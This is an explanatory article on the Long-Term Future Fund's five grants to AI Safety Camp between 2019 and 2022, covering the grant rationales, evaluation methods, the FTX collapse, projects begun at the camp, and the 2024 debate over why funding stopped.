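# Long-Term Future Fund grants to AI Safety Camp since 2019

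## The fund, the camp and the list of grants

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a program in which small teams of newcomers each work on a research project in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Volunteers started it in 2018, and it has run in separate editions since, at first partly in person and later online. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pool of donations from which a small group of managers made grants to projects meant to improve the long-term future, many of them in AI safety. Between 2019 and 2022, the fund made five known grants for the camp, totaling $252,500.

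According to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the parent organization shut down the fund and launched a successor, and the old fund no longer accepts applications or donations. The successor mostly makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. All five camp grants would fit that range, though the new fund mainly looks for early-stage projects.

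### How the fund worked

EA Funds grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. Donors to the LTFF gave to the common pool, and the managers chose the projects. The fund's description on Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public, mentions research and advocacy against existential risks, the promotion of long-term thinking, and training for people who work on such risks, which is the category the camp belongs to.

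In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund made grants in rounds. Its *April 2019* (2019) payout report describes one of them. The managers took applications for about a month, then reopened them for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. They decided on the grants through a mixture of independent votes and discussion. The donation was equal to about four fifths of the $875,150 they granted, so the size of a round could depend a good deal on unexpected donations.

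Formally, the fund's managers only recommended grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran EA Funds at the time, had to approve each one, and it did not approve two of those recommended in the April 2019 round. One did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a private donor funded the other before CEA had decided.

After a round, the manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote up the reasons for it, in as much detail as time allowed. The payout reports therefore mostly give the views of a grant's advocate, not those of less enthusiastic colleagues. This matters less for the camp grants because their advocate, Oliver Habryka, made a point of publishing his hesitations along with his reasons. Habryka, who also worked on the discussion site LessWrong, wrote all four published rationales for these grants.

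In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, Habryka explained that he could pick from the pool of applicants but had little time to encourage new projects or improve existing ones. Many of his grants went to projects that were "among the only available projects" of a kind he thought important, provided they cleared "a moderate bar for quality". So an LTFF grant in those years did not necessarily mean that a manager thought the project was very good.

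By early 2021 the procedure had become somewhat more formal. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists three regular managers (Asya Bergal as chair, Adam Gleave and Habryka) and three guest managers, invited to serve temporarily under close supervision. The managers scored applications, and four of the six gave one researcher's request the top score. Managers with a connection to an applicant could stay out of the vote and the final discussion, as Evan Hubinger did for a researcher he was already working with. The fund also used average manager scores to judge the quality of its applications. It reported that in the November 2020 round the number of applications tripled and the number of high-quality ones doubled.

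In July 2021, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) announced two changes that affect what anyone can now find out about the fund's grants. The fund had replaced rounds with rolling applications, and grantees could choose whether to have a public report. Until then, the fund had made some grants anonymously, but it normally required a public report, which it showed to grantees before publication.

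The fund was also growing quickly. It spent $1.4 million in all of 2020. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 327 grants and $12.16 million paid out in the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to about 90 a month in early 2023. With so many grants to cover, the managers wrote up only about fifteen at any length and gave the rest, including the camp's last known grant, a line each in a table.

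Donors finance the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and some have given much more than others. In 2021 the fund received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a separate grantmaker that also supported the camp directly. In 2022 about 45% of the LTFF's funding came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

### What an edition consists of

Linda Linsefors started the first camp in 2018, and Remmelt Ellen co-founded it. Other people led individual camps. Johannes Heidecke was the main organizer of the second camp, then advised the team behind the third and handled its fundraising.

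The third camp, held near Madrid in April 2019, followed the original design. Participants worked together online for several weeks on a narrowly defined question, then met in person for nine days of intensive work. Advisors from established AI safety organizations helped narrow the proposals to projects a team of beginners could manage. In the application to the Long-Term Future Fund, Heidecke argued that many young people wanted to enter the field, but experienced researchers had no time to supervise them individually. A camp could use a little of an expert's time to choose and frame a project, and leave most of the work to the team.

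For the fourth camp, the organizers planned to emphasize the start more, with three or four days for generating projects and forming teams. The weeks online would follow, then a retreat of six or seven days, and mentoring afterwards. They had room for 25 to 30 participants. Most projects would be in technical AI safety, with some in policy and strategy. In later editions, which moved online, research leads took over much of the early work. Each research lead proposes a project, writes its plan and then leads the team.

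The camp spends its money mainly on venues for in-person editions, such as a house near Madrid, salaries for the organizers, and stipends for the time of participants or research leads. An online edition needs no venue, so nearly all of its spending is on people's time. The LTFF's 2022 grant was only for participant stipends. Ellen later reported on Manifund that the camp had found new money, which went to back pay and salaries for the tenth edition, with some left over for stipends for participants from low-income countries.

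The cost of an edition per person is hard to say. The fund's $41,000 grant for the fourth camp comes to roughly $1,370 to $1,640 per planned participant, but that is the full cost only if no one else contributed. It also leaves out the time that participants, organizers and advisors could have spent on something else, which the organizers counted as the main direct cost in their application to the fund.

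### The five known grants

Each grant paid towards a particular edition. The fund never gave the camp a standing budget.

| Round or date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose | Edition | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $25,000 | Johannes Heidecke | Camp for aspiring alignment researchers | Third, near Madrid | 2.9% of $875,150 |
| August 2019 | $41,000 | AI Safety Camp | Research program for prospective AI safety researchers | Fourth | 9.9% of $415,697 |
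| November 2019 | $29,000 | AI Safety Camp Toronto | Team work on concrete problems in AI safety | Toronto, "#5" in the report | 6.2% of $471,000 |
| January 2021 (May 2021 report) | $85,000 | Remmelt Ellen; "AI Safety Camp" in the report | Virtual and physical camp where participants test their fit for research | No number given | 5.1% of $1,650,795 |
| December 2022 | $72,500 | Remmelt Ellen | Participant stipends | AI Safety Camp Virtual 2023 | 0.6% of $12.16 million |

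The fund's reports can be dated later than the grants they cover. The April 2019 report has a payout date of March 21, and the grant in the May 2021 report appears under January 2021 in the grants database, EA Funds' public list of awards. The camp's edition numbers are also inconsistent. Habryka (2019) used both "AI Safety Camp Toronto" and "AI Safety Camp #5" for the same grant, and the camp's own numbering sometimes differs from the fund's.

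The November 2019 report also has a small discrepancy. Its total is $466,000 at the top and $471,000 below the list of grants. The fifteen listed grants add up to $466,000, but the camp's share rounds to 6.2% with either total. The report for 2022 and 2023 has three totals, for money recommended ($13.0 million), money paid out ($12.16 million) and a headline figure in between. The camp's rounded share is the same with all three.

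The camp went from a minor grantee to a fairly large one relative to others in the same rounds. Its $25,000 grant in April 2019 was the fourth-smallest of 21. Its $41,000 grant that August was the third-largest of 13, although Habryka was less certain about it than about any other grant he recommended in that round. Its $85,000 grant in 2021 was the fifth-largest of 27.

The 0.6% at the bottom of the table is low mostly because it compares a grant with sixteen months of spending by a much richer fund, while the earlier percentages compare a grant with a single round. The LTFF paid out an average of about $2.3 million a quarter over those sixteen months, and $72,500 is about 3% of that. This is still somewhat lower than the share in most of the earlier rounds. Across all five reports, the camp received about 1.6% of the money.

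No grant to Linsefors by name is known, and none to the camp itself beyond these five. The fund also supported a few people doing projects at the camp. The May 2021 report lists $3,273 to David Reber for planned research there. Bergal and colleagues list three more grants from 2022: $2,000 to Kevin Wang and $10,000 to Jan Kirchner for camp projects, and $22,000 to Jacques Thibodeau to continue one. The $252,500 excludes these four grants, which total $37,273, because they went to individuals for their own research and not to the people running the program.

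A search by name can miss grants, especially after 2021. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, who had received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. Many of the grants that do appear in the table list the grantee as "Anonymous". One of these, from February 2022, is for $32,568 and is described only as "AI safety field-building", which could fit many people and programs.

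## The three grants of 2019

Oliver Habryka recommended all three grants of 2019. In both April and August, he described something he would want to do before funding the camp again. He did not take the April step, and his short November write-up does not make clear whether he took the August one.

### April: the camp near Madrid

Johannes Heidecke's application to the fund contained more information about how participants felt about the camp than about what they did afterwards. He wrote that the organizers surveyed participants right after each camp and again at intervals, and tracked career decisions, collaborations and output such as blog posts and articles. He linked to overviews of past research projects and to feedback from the first two camps.

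One of those documents was probably AI Safety Camp's summary of feedback from the second camp, near Prague, where 21 participants filled in a form. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the camp 4.7 out of 5, the intensive research period 4.5, the weeks of preparation 3.3, and the way the camp generated research topics 3.2. One participant had been "hoping for more support from senior researchers", and had expected it after the admission interview. Another praised the detailed comments that three advisors had given their team. These ratings are decent evidence that participants enjoyed the camp and thought it was a good use of their time, but they were collected too early to show whether anyone became a better researcher.

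In the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Habryka wrote that he had talked with various past participants and heard broadly good things. He had a positive impression of the organizers but did not know any of them very well. From the material and testimonials he had seen, he thought the camp steered people towards a technical approach to AI safety, with rigorous reasoning and clear explanations. He was not sure he had observed any significant positive outcomes, but thought this might be because he had lost touch with the European community.

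Europe was central to his case. He saw few opportunities there for people who wanted to work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), so he was particularly interested in funding events there. But he realized that the lack of alternatives also made the grant riskier. The camp and the people involved in it might become the main center for alignment work in Europe, and if they were not good enough, the field there could have problems for a long time.

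He worried most about conflict. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that disputes between people had made the experience worse for many participants, and he thought a serious conflict at a long residential event was the most likely way for the grant to do a lot of harm. He also expected that some people would inevitably not get along with the others for cultural reasons. He wanted the organizers to think about how such people could still enter the field, though he did not know how to make that possible himself.

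Nicole Ross, who worked on EA Grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had similar concerns. EA Grants had also considered funding the camp, but she and Habryka agreed that the Long-Term Future Fund should make the grant instead. Ross thought the camp might put off people who would have been very good for the field, either because they had bad experiences there or because they were much more talented than the other participants and formed a low opinion of AI safety. She also pointed out that a residential event can lead to harm and bad publicity, for example if someone is sexually harassed, and that the organizers might need support or advice to handle such a case well.

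Despite all this, Habryka concluded that the effects were very likely positive and the cost was small compared to the expected impact. He was "relatively confident" that the grant was a good bet. If the camp applied again, he planned to talk with its organizers in more depth before supporting it a second time.

The camp took place from April 26 to May 5, 2019. According to AI Safety Camp's records, 28 participants worked in nine teams, at a cost of about €750 per participant. The organizers received €21,980 in total, close to the value of $25,000 at the time, so the fund probably paid for nearly the whole event. Participants were a little less happy than at the previous camp, but still rated it 4.5 out of 5 overall. The organizers later heard mixed opinions from some of the more advanced participants, and one experienced researcher and organizer's rough verdict was that the camp was "on the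 edge of fundable". The organizers themselves considered it probably their least well-organized edition.

### August: the AI Safety Research Program

The next application reached the fund within months. This time the organizers listed some results: two conference papers, several software projects, about ten blog posts, and several people who had entered the field sooner than they otherwise would have. They called these examples anecdotal and admitted it was hard to know what would have happened without the camp. They planned a larger survey of past participants for later in 2019. The Madrid projects were still in progress and had no public summary.

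The organizers also responded to the worry about conflict. Participants would have people to turn to on site and an outside contact they could approach anonymously, and the organizers would check on their well-being during the online weeks too. They argued that the camp was needed because internships and the summer program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, had few places and were mostly in the United States.

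Habryka's doubts about this grant came mainly from a lack of information. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, he wrote that he had received little evidence about how either of the last two camps had gone, and thought it possible that they were not leading to much good work. He added that he had no evidence of bad work. He had low expectations of most projects of this kind and had not looked closely enough at this one to change them.

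His biggest concern was mentorship. He thought much of the value of such a retreat came from contact with experienced researchers, and he suspected that a lack of it explained some of the problems he saw in the camp's output. Going by the camp's website, everyone at the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or a code repository, which he considered a very good sign. But he could not find any comments on this work from alignment researchers, perhaps partly because it takes a long time to understand someone else's code. Participants might have finished their projects without learning whether their ideas were any good, and he considered feedback on research directions one of the most important things for a newcomer.

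He then talked further with the organizers and heard that they were already changing the format, independently of his comments. They were renaming the camp the AI Safety Research Program, and experienced researchers would attend the new opening workshop. This made him more optimistic. Having those researchers there addressed part of the problem, because an experienced researcher can steer a beginner away from a poor question before the team has spent weeks on it. It did less to address the lack of feedback on finished work, which he had noticed on the website. That feedback would depend largely on the mentoring the organizers planned for after the retreat.

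Habryka ended by saying that he hoped the camps were going well, but that he would not fund another "without spending significantly more time investigating the program", a firmer condition than he had set in April.

In an addendum, he wrote that after signing off on the grant he had learned that some of the feedback he had received was about a different event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School, which had some of the same organizers. He therefore had "even less information" than he had thought. He also admitted that he had not had the conversation he wanted before any renewal; the exchange about the format was evidently not what he had in mind. He had expected at least six months between applications, but the new one came in the next round and he did not find the time.

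Habryka did not say how much of the feedback was about the wrong event, whether that feedback had been favorable, or whether he would still have recommended the grant if he had known. He deserves credit for publishing the mistake, since probably nobody outside the fund would have found out otherwise. Still, his case for the grant was already thin. It rested largely on the new format, the low cost, the lack of alternatives in Europe and the fact that "some promising people" had attended.

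The program went ahead on a slightly smaller scale than planned. According to its website, AISRP, the program ran from October 2019 to March 2020. Forty-four people applied, each with a research proposal, and the organizers accepted 20. The participants spent two weeks commenting on each other's ideas online, then met for a five-day workshop on a farm near Oxford. If the organizers spent the whole $41,000 and had no other income, the program cost $2,050 per participant, more than twice as much as the Madrid camp.

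### November: Toronto

The third grant, of $29,000, was for the first camp in North America. In a three-sentence explanation, Habryka wrote that his reasoning was mostly the same as before, that he had contacted more past participants and their replies were "overall, quite positive", and that he had come to see programs like the camp as more important than he had first believed.

Contacting more participants was an improvement after the mix-up in August, but he did not say how many there were, which camps they had attended or what he had asked them. He also did not return to the question of mentorship. Three sentences are not enough to judge whether this amounted to "significantly more time".

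The earlier reasoning did not apply very well to Toronto either. One of the main arguments in both earlier rounds had been that Europe had few other openings, which was not relevant to a camp in Canada. Of the seven organizers in the camp's record, only Remmelt Ellen had helped run an earlier edition, so the good reports from past participants were mostly about other people's work. The August grant could not yet have shown results, since the program it paid for had started only in October.

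The write-up was short because the managers were busy with internal restructuring and fundraising. Habryka planned to publish more detailed explanations within a few weeks. He posted the same short write-ups on the EA Forum on January 5 (Habryka 2020, *Long-Term Future Fund*) and took questions there. On January 14 he told a reader that he still hoped to write more and had set aside some time in February. The discussion under the post does not include a longer account of the camp grant.

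Ozzie Gooen, who had received grants from the fund for his work on forecasting tools, asked who was supposed to pay for small and medium-sized groups over the long term. Habryka replied that the fund should support larger projects at first, until they had achieved enough for bigger funders such as Open Philanthropy to evaluate them more easily. He was also open to longer support for groups of about two to six employees, which he thought were too small to be worth those funders' attention. When Gooen pressed him, Habryka named the camp as one of the medium-sized organizations the fund had supported.

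### What a low price could justify

In the April round, the fund also gave five people $30,000 each for their own research. By comparison, $25,000 for a camp of 28 people looks cheap. The grant was probably worth the money if it led even one or two participants to do good research that they would not otherwise have done. A funder does not need strong evidence to think this might happen, so the April grant seems reasonable as a first bet.

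But the argument gets weaker each time a funder repeats it. Much of the value of a cheap trial lies in what the funder learns from it, and the camp kept applying again before anyone could have learned much. Habryka had said in the public discussion of the April grants that the managers lacked the time to follow up on most projects, and that he expected to look at past results in detail when grantees applied again. This check failed the first time the camp reapplied. The fund gave it a larger grant in August, when it could have given a smaller one or held the money back until he had talked to the organizers.

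He had also warned in April against skipping this kind of work. When the managers knew nothing about an applicant beyond the application, he thought they needed to spend another five to ten hours on interviews and references, and that without this the average grant would do more harm than good. He knew more than that about the camp, since he had talked to participants and seen some of the output, but part of what he thought he knew in August was about another event.

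A cheap camp can also do as much harm as an expensive one, and perhaps more if the organizers save money on staff. The dangers that Habryka and Ross described (a serious conflict, a case of harassment, talented people put off the field, a mediocre group at the center of European alignment work) are no smaller when the grant is small. Habryka did not claim that the downside was small, and in April he called the grant "higher-risk". He thought the good effects were likely enough to outweigh it, but that was a judgment about the quality of the camp, which he knew least about.

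Habryka was very happy with the August grants compared with what he thought donors would otherwise have done with the money, such as giving to the largest organizations in the field. The case for the grants is less clear when they are compared with the other applications. He later told readers that the fund had rejected some projects about as good as those it funded, and three that he considered better than many of the funded ones. The grant he was least sure of is a natural candidate to have been dropped instead.

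His candor gave readers enough information to question the camp grants, but nobody seems to have done so. Readers argued at length about other decisions, such as $28,000 for copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction in April and the support for the Center for Applied Rationality in August, but hardly mentioned the camp.

### Toronto goes online

In its call for applications, AI Safety Camp promised participants free places at a camp in Toronto in early 2020, with the fund's grant covering room and board. The pandemic disrupted this plan, and by April 18 the *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* listed the in-person event as cancelled and a virtual camp as in preparation. The virtual camp ran from May 1 to 10, with 24 participants in six teams.

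Participants' average satisfaction was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.5 in Madrid, although the organizers had changed the wording of the question. The camp's record also includes a rating for mentors and feedback for the first time. This was the subject of Habryka's main worry in August, and its score of 3.7 was one of the lower ones on the form. The score doesn't separate the effect of the mentoring itself from that of the sudden move online.

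AI Safety Camp's own list numbers the Toronto camp 4, while Habryka called it "#5", probably because an earlier camp was renamed in 2019. The organizers had applied to the fund for a "4th AI Safety Camp", which made Toronto the fifth. The fourth camp then became the AI Safety Research Program, and AI Safety Camp left it off its list.

| Event | Number in applications and fund reports | Number in the camp's record |
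|---|---|---|
| Madrid, April to May 2019 | 3 | 3 |
| AI Safety Research Program, October 2019 to March 2020 | 4 | None |
| Toronto, online in May 2020 | 5 | 4 |
| Online camp, January to May 2021 | None given | 5 |

The move online also left the organizers with unspent money. They had raised $40,014 for the Toronto camp, nearly three quarters of it from the fund, but spent only $11,162 because they had no travel, rooms or meals to pay for. They carried the remaining $28,852 over to the 2021 camp, which was also online. It received no new funding and cost $10,191, leaving $18,660.

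## The 2021 grant, the alumni survey and the 2022 stipends

The Long-Term Future Fund made its largest grant to AI Safety Camp while the camp was still using money left over from Toronto. The grant was $85,000 for a virtual and a physical camp, nearly as much as the three 2019 grants combined.

This time Habryka investigated before recommending the money. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, he wrote that investigating seemed important because the fund was the camp's "most central and reliable funder". He did not mention the condition he had set in August 2019, but this is the first grant for which he clearly met it.

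### What the alumni told him

Habryka sent some past participants a survey asking how they had benefited from the camp, and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. Some reported very substantial benefits, and none had noticed any substantial harm. Everyone he contacted thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less valuable than what they would otherwise have done with their time. He concluded that the downside was fairly limited. He still worried about mentorship, which as far as he could tell had not improved much.

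He did not publish the questions, how many people he asked, how many answered, or which editions they had attended. The survey cannot have been large, because the four editions and the AI Safety Research Program that had finished by early 2021 had about 120 places in total. On Manifund, Ellen later called the third and fourth editions the lowest in quality, because he was burned out during one and the pandemic disrupted the other. Good reports from those two would therefore be more impressive than good reports from the first two, which were mostly organized by different people.

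Talking to successful alumni is a sensible way to find out whether and how a camp can change a career. They can describe what they were doing before, whom they met and what they would have done instead, which a satisfaction form doesn't capture. A funder hoping for one or two good researchers per camp might need only a few such cases. But the funder can't learn from these conversations how often the camp changes careers, because they leave out everyone it did nothing for, and some of the successful alumni would have done well anyway.

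The method is worse at detecting harm. In 2019, Nicole Ross worried that talented people might leave the field after a bad experience at the camp. Such people would not be among the alumni doing promising work, and they might well ignore a survey too. So the absence of reported harm is the least secure of Habryka's findings, although much of his case depends on it.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, made a separate informal inquiry in May 2022. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, he estimated that the camp was about 35% a test of fit for the field, 30% signalling (showing others what one can do) and 15% research for its own sake. The participants he asked acknowledged that the camp was short and that they could have been more ambitious. They often valued what they had learned about themselves more than what they had learned about AI. This fits Habryka's findings fairly well. A camp can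 help someone choose a career without producing much useful research, but its value then depends a good deal on whether anyone hires or trains that person afterwards. Steiner thought more organizations should try to do so.

### Supply and demand

Habryka had also come to believe that people new to alignment wanted workshops and social events more than he had realized. He thought there was enough demand for several programs like the camp, so funding this one would not substantially crowd out the others. Because there were few similar events, he doubted that a better camp would replace this one if it closed, and thought that refusing the grant would just leave fewer events.

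Ozzie Gooen, by then a guest manager at the fund, reasoned similarly about a summer research program for students in Switzerland. He thought an earlier program in Oxford had been good but too small, which made him more optimistic about adding another.

The camp's own application numbers did not yet show much excess demand. According to AI Safety Camp's records, 69 people applied for the Madrid camp, and the organizers accepted 32 of 36 applicants for the camp planned for Toronto and 23 of 39 for the 2021 edition. But the pandemic may have kept some people away, and Habryka was talking about the field as a whole. The next edition had 229 applicants and 49 acceptances, which fits his claim much better, though its well-known mentors may have attracted some of the applicants.

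Habryka's doubt that a better camp would appear soon looked too pessimistic about a year later. SERI MATS, a program that pairs junior researchers with established ones, offered the kind of mentoring he had found lacking at the camp, and in June 2022 the fund gave it $316,000, more than all five camp grants combined. He was right that the camp would not crowd out such a program. According to Bergal and colleagues, junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment work when SERI MATS was founded, which also supports his view that such programs were scarce.

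What newcomers want can also differ from what a field needs. Habryka made this point in the same May 2021 report, when explaining an $80,000 grant to Logan Strohl for work on research methods. He thought that helping people make progress on ill-defined problems was a much tighter bottleneck than getting more people involved, because additional researchers were struggling to find anywhere to contribute. If so, high demand for places at a camp is a weaker reason to fund it than it first seems. He could still have thought the camp worthwhile for the few who would find something useful to do, but that case depends on the camp's quality, while the supply argument would apply to almost any decent program for beginners.

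### The two camps

Both planned camps eventually took place. The organizers had already started the 2021 camp, and they used the new grant for the sixth and seventh camps.

The sixth camp was virtual and ran from January to June 2022, with 45 participants in 13 teams. The organizers also changed the format in a way that addressed Habryka's main concern. adamShimi (2021) explained in *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* that participants would work on open problems that mentors such as John Wentworth and Beth Barnes had proposed and would supervise. Participants would work about an hour on normal working days and seven hours on weekend sprint days.

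Participants rated mentoring and feedback 4.1 out of 5, up from 3.6 the year before. This is the best sign that mentorship improved after the grant, but only 19 of the 45 participants filled in the form, compared with nearly everyone in 2021. It is also hard to tell whether the improvement lasted, because the organizers replaced the mentors with research leads in 2023 and the camp's record has no mentoring score for that edition. They later presented the change as an advantage, since the camp no longer had to compete with other programs for scarce mentor time.

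The physical camp, the seventh edition, met near Prague from October 9 to 18, 2022, eighteen months after the fund's payout date. It was by invitation only, with 11 people on site and one working remotely. It cost about $2,000 per participant, compared with $67 in operating costs for the virtual camp.

The camp's records list the whole $85,000 as funding for the sixth edition, with a note that it was also meant for the seventh. Operating costs for the two editions were roughly $27,000, about a third of the grant. The rest may have gone to salaries or stipends, which are not included in those costs. However, the camp had other income by then, and its published accounts do not show which grants paid for which expenses.

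### FTX and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

By mid-2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was no longer the camp's largest funder. EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* entry lists the camp's funding up to July of that year as $290,000 from the Future Fund, $180,000 from EA Funds and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The EA Funds figure equals the sum of the four LTFF grants up to 2021. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave the camp more than all the LTFF's grants to the camp combined.

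The SFF money came from a grant round in the second half of 2021. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $130,000 from Jaan Tallinn for the camp's general support. Tallinn also gave $1,417,000 to the LTFF in that round. The round's six advisers included Habryka and Barnes, who was a mentor for the 2022 camp. The process was designed to favor projects that at least one adviser was excited about, but the announcement does not identify who favored the camp.

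The EA Forum entry cites the Future Fund's own list of grants for the $290,000. The camp has also confirmed that it received FTX money, but did not give that total. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, which meant that the bankruptcy estate might demand money back from organizations that had received it. The organizers wrote in *Funding case*, an appeal for donations to the tenth edition, that they had frozen $255,000 to cover such claims.

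After FTX collapsed, the organizers did not pay the stipends they had promised for the Prague camp, and they cited FTX as the reason in their records. In early 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, without success. In June they froze a year's salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Ellen then decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers.

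### The stipends for 2023

In December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy, the fund granted Ellen $72,500 for participant stipends at the 2023 virtual camp. Bergal and colleagues gave no reasons for the grant. There is no way to tell which manager evaluated it, whether anyone repeated the alumni survey, or what the fund thought of the new format with research leads.

The timing suggests that the stipend grant was meant to replace lost funding. In its call for applications, AI Safety Camp (2023) said it could not promise stipends because "a confirmed grant fell through" and another grantmaker was evaluating a replacement. If the money came, team members could choose to receive at least $500 a month, and up to $2,000 for full-time work. The camp did not name either grantmaker. Most likely the lost grant was FTX money and the LTFF was considering the replacement, although the fund dates its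 decision to December, before applications for the camp opened on January 5.

The camp asked for money at a bad time. The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because there was less money for long-term projects, and it estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of its earlier grants that year. Only three of the grants in its public table are from December. The managers may have funded the camp because they still rated it fairly highly, or only because they didn't want an edition to lose its stipends at the last minute.

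The organizers restricted the stipends and paid out $30,750, less than half of the grant. If all of that came from the LTFF, $41,750 remained, and the camp's records for the edition do not show what happened to it. The camp went ahead with 65 team members and 14 research leads. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.6 out of 10, down from 8.7 in the previous virtual edition. The uncertainty about money may have contributed to the lower rating, but the format had also changed.

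### Grants to projects begun at the camp

AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for its eleventh edition lists about $1.4 million in grants to projects that teams started at the camp. Six of the grants, worth about $179,000, came from the LTFF.

| Edition | Project | LTFF grant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey on AI risk scenarios | $5,000 |
| 5 | Pessimistic agents (David Reber) | $3,273 |
| 5 | Multi-objective alignment | $26,000 |
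| 6 | Language models as tools for alignment | $10,000 |
| 6 | Modularity in neural networks | $125,000 |
| 9 | VAISU, an online AI safety unconference | $10,000 |

The list leaves out grants to Kevin Wang and Jacques Thibodeau totaling $24,000. It also omits $72,560 that the fund gave Lucius Bushnaq in January 2023 for further work on modularity, the division of a neural network into parts with separate functions. These grants bring the total to about $276,000, somewhat more than the fund gave the camp.

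This money shows that a funder expected good work, not that the camp works. The LTFF was also judging the products of a program it had already decided to support. If its managers were wrong about what useful alignment research looks like, they would probably misjudge both the camp and its projects. LTFF grants were not especially rare. Between January 2022 and April 2023, when the fund awarded $161,000 of the $179,000, it accepted half of the applications that passed its first look.

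Reber's grant is the only one of the six with a detailed public rationale. Reber wanted to build a working demonstration of a "pessimistic" agent, an AI design meant to act cautiously around things it does not understand. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application, had mixed feelings because he suspected that the theory's safety guarantees would not hold in deep learning, the method behind modern AI systems. He supported it mainly because Reber would be working with Michael Cohen, whose earlier research he respected, and because he expected Reber to learn from the project and go on to more theoretical work. The small size of the grant was a minor factor. Hubinger's write-up mentions the camp only as the place where Reber planned to do the work. Reber had not yet done it, so the grant cannot have been a response to results from the camp.

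The modularity grants are better evidence. The fund gave Bushnaq and two colleagues $125,000 in May 2022, while the camp was still running, and supported the work again after raising its standards. In a comment on *Funding case*, Bushnaq wrote that the camp had got him into the field and that he knew of no other formal program that could have replaced it. He added that the research still influenced his work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. This is one person's recollection, posted under an appeal for donations, but unlike the size of a grant, it gives some evidence of what would have happened without the camp.

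Grants from other funders are more independent evidence, though less independent than they look in the list. Modeling Cooperation, one of the largest recipients, began as a project at the Madrid camp. It received $83,000 from Tallinn in the same 2021 SFF round that supported the camp, and Habryka was one of that round's advisers.

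## Why the fund stopped paying, and who paid instead

Oliver Habryka's January 2024 comment is the best public explanation of why the Long-Term Future Fund stopped supporting the camp. He was responding to *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Ellen and Linsefors, 2024), an appeal for donations by the camp's organizers. He wrote that he had looked at the camp again for the fund and recommended against a grant.

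### What Habryka judged

In 2021 Habryka had asked alumni what the camp had done for them. This time he mostly judged the research leads and teams listed for the upcoming edition, and almost none of them excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked but decided there were too few. He thought the leads were much worse than in past years, and because the camp now depended more on them, he gave its past record less weight. He still felt "pretty good" about the earlier grants but expected much less from camps after 2021.

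In the research-lead format, anyone could apply to lead a project, and those accepted interviewed and chose their own teammates. The organizers helped with project plans where necessary. Linda Linsefors explained that leads did not have to be mentors, and she considered leading a project much easier than general mentoring. The camp could therefore draw on many more people and grow.

This change made Habryka's new approach reasonable, because praise from people who had worked under established mentors in 2022 is weak evidence about a team led by someone unknown. But he was relying on his own view of which research is promising, and experienced people in AI safety disagree a lot about that.

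The ninth edition, in early 2024, also had two streams. Remmelt Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can) safe, so he ran a stream for projects that aimed to restrict AI development. Linsefors, who ran the other, much larger stream, thought alignment was probably possible but needed more time, so she was happy to have Ellen's projects too. Each could accept projects without the other's approval. Ellen's four projects dealt with specifying what a model should be used for, journalism about misuses of generative AI, legal action by creative professionals, and possible messages to the US Congress.

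Habryka's account is hard to reconcile with the fund's last known grant to the camp. He thought he had evaluated the virtual camp of 2023, but the fund granted stipends for that edition in December 2022. He may have evaluated a separate application, or other managers may have disagreed with him. Neither he nor the fund has explained the discrepancy.

He may also have misremembered the year. In their December 2023 appeal, the organizers quoted the person who had evaluated them in the last round for both the LTFF and SFF, whom Ellen later identified as Habryka. He said he was not very interested in most of their projects, or in the stream on uncontrollable AI. The ninth edition had such a stream, so the quote could be about an application for that edition, but this doesn't settle the question. The quote does show that one person's opinion counted at two of the camp's main funders, shortly after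 the third, FTX's Future Fund, had collapsed.

### Papers, competitors and careers

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought there was an over 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. He asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp, and began writing one himself.

He argued that MATS, formerly SERI MATS, had become more prestigious, so the camp probably no longer attracted the best people. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but said the camp was meant for people MATS did not accept. She argued that anyone who thought only programs like MATS were worth running would have to believe both that only top talent matters and that these programs never reject anyone worth accepting. Some of the camp's participants had later got into MATS. The camp was also part-time and online, so people with jobs could join.

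Ryan Kidd of MATS partly supported her second point. He wrote that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and that many of those it rejected were very capable, so there are plenty of people for a second program to help. This doesn't settle Habryka's concern about whether a project under an inexperienced lead helps them.

Kwa also looked at the papers the camp listed as its own. Only two were from 2022 or later, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. Lucius Bushnaq, who had taken part in 2022, replied that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so the rate had not dropped much. He was roughly right about the yearly rate, but later editions had more participants, and some of their papers may not have been out yet. The numbers are too small to show much either way.

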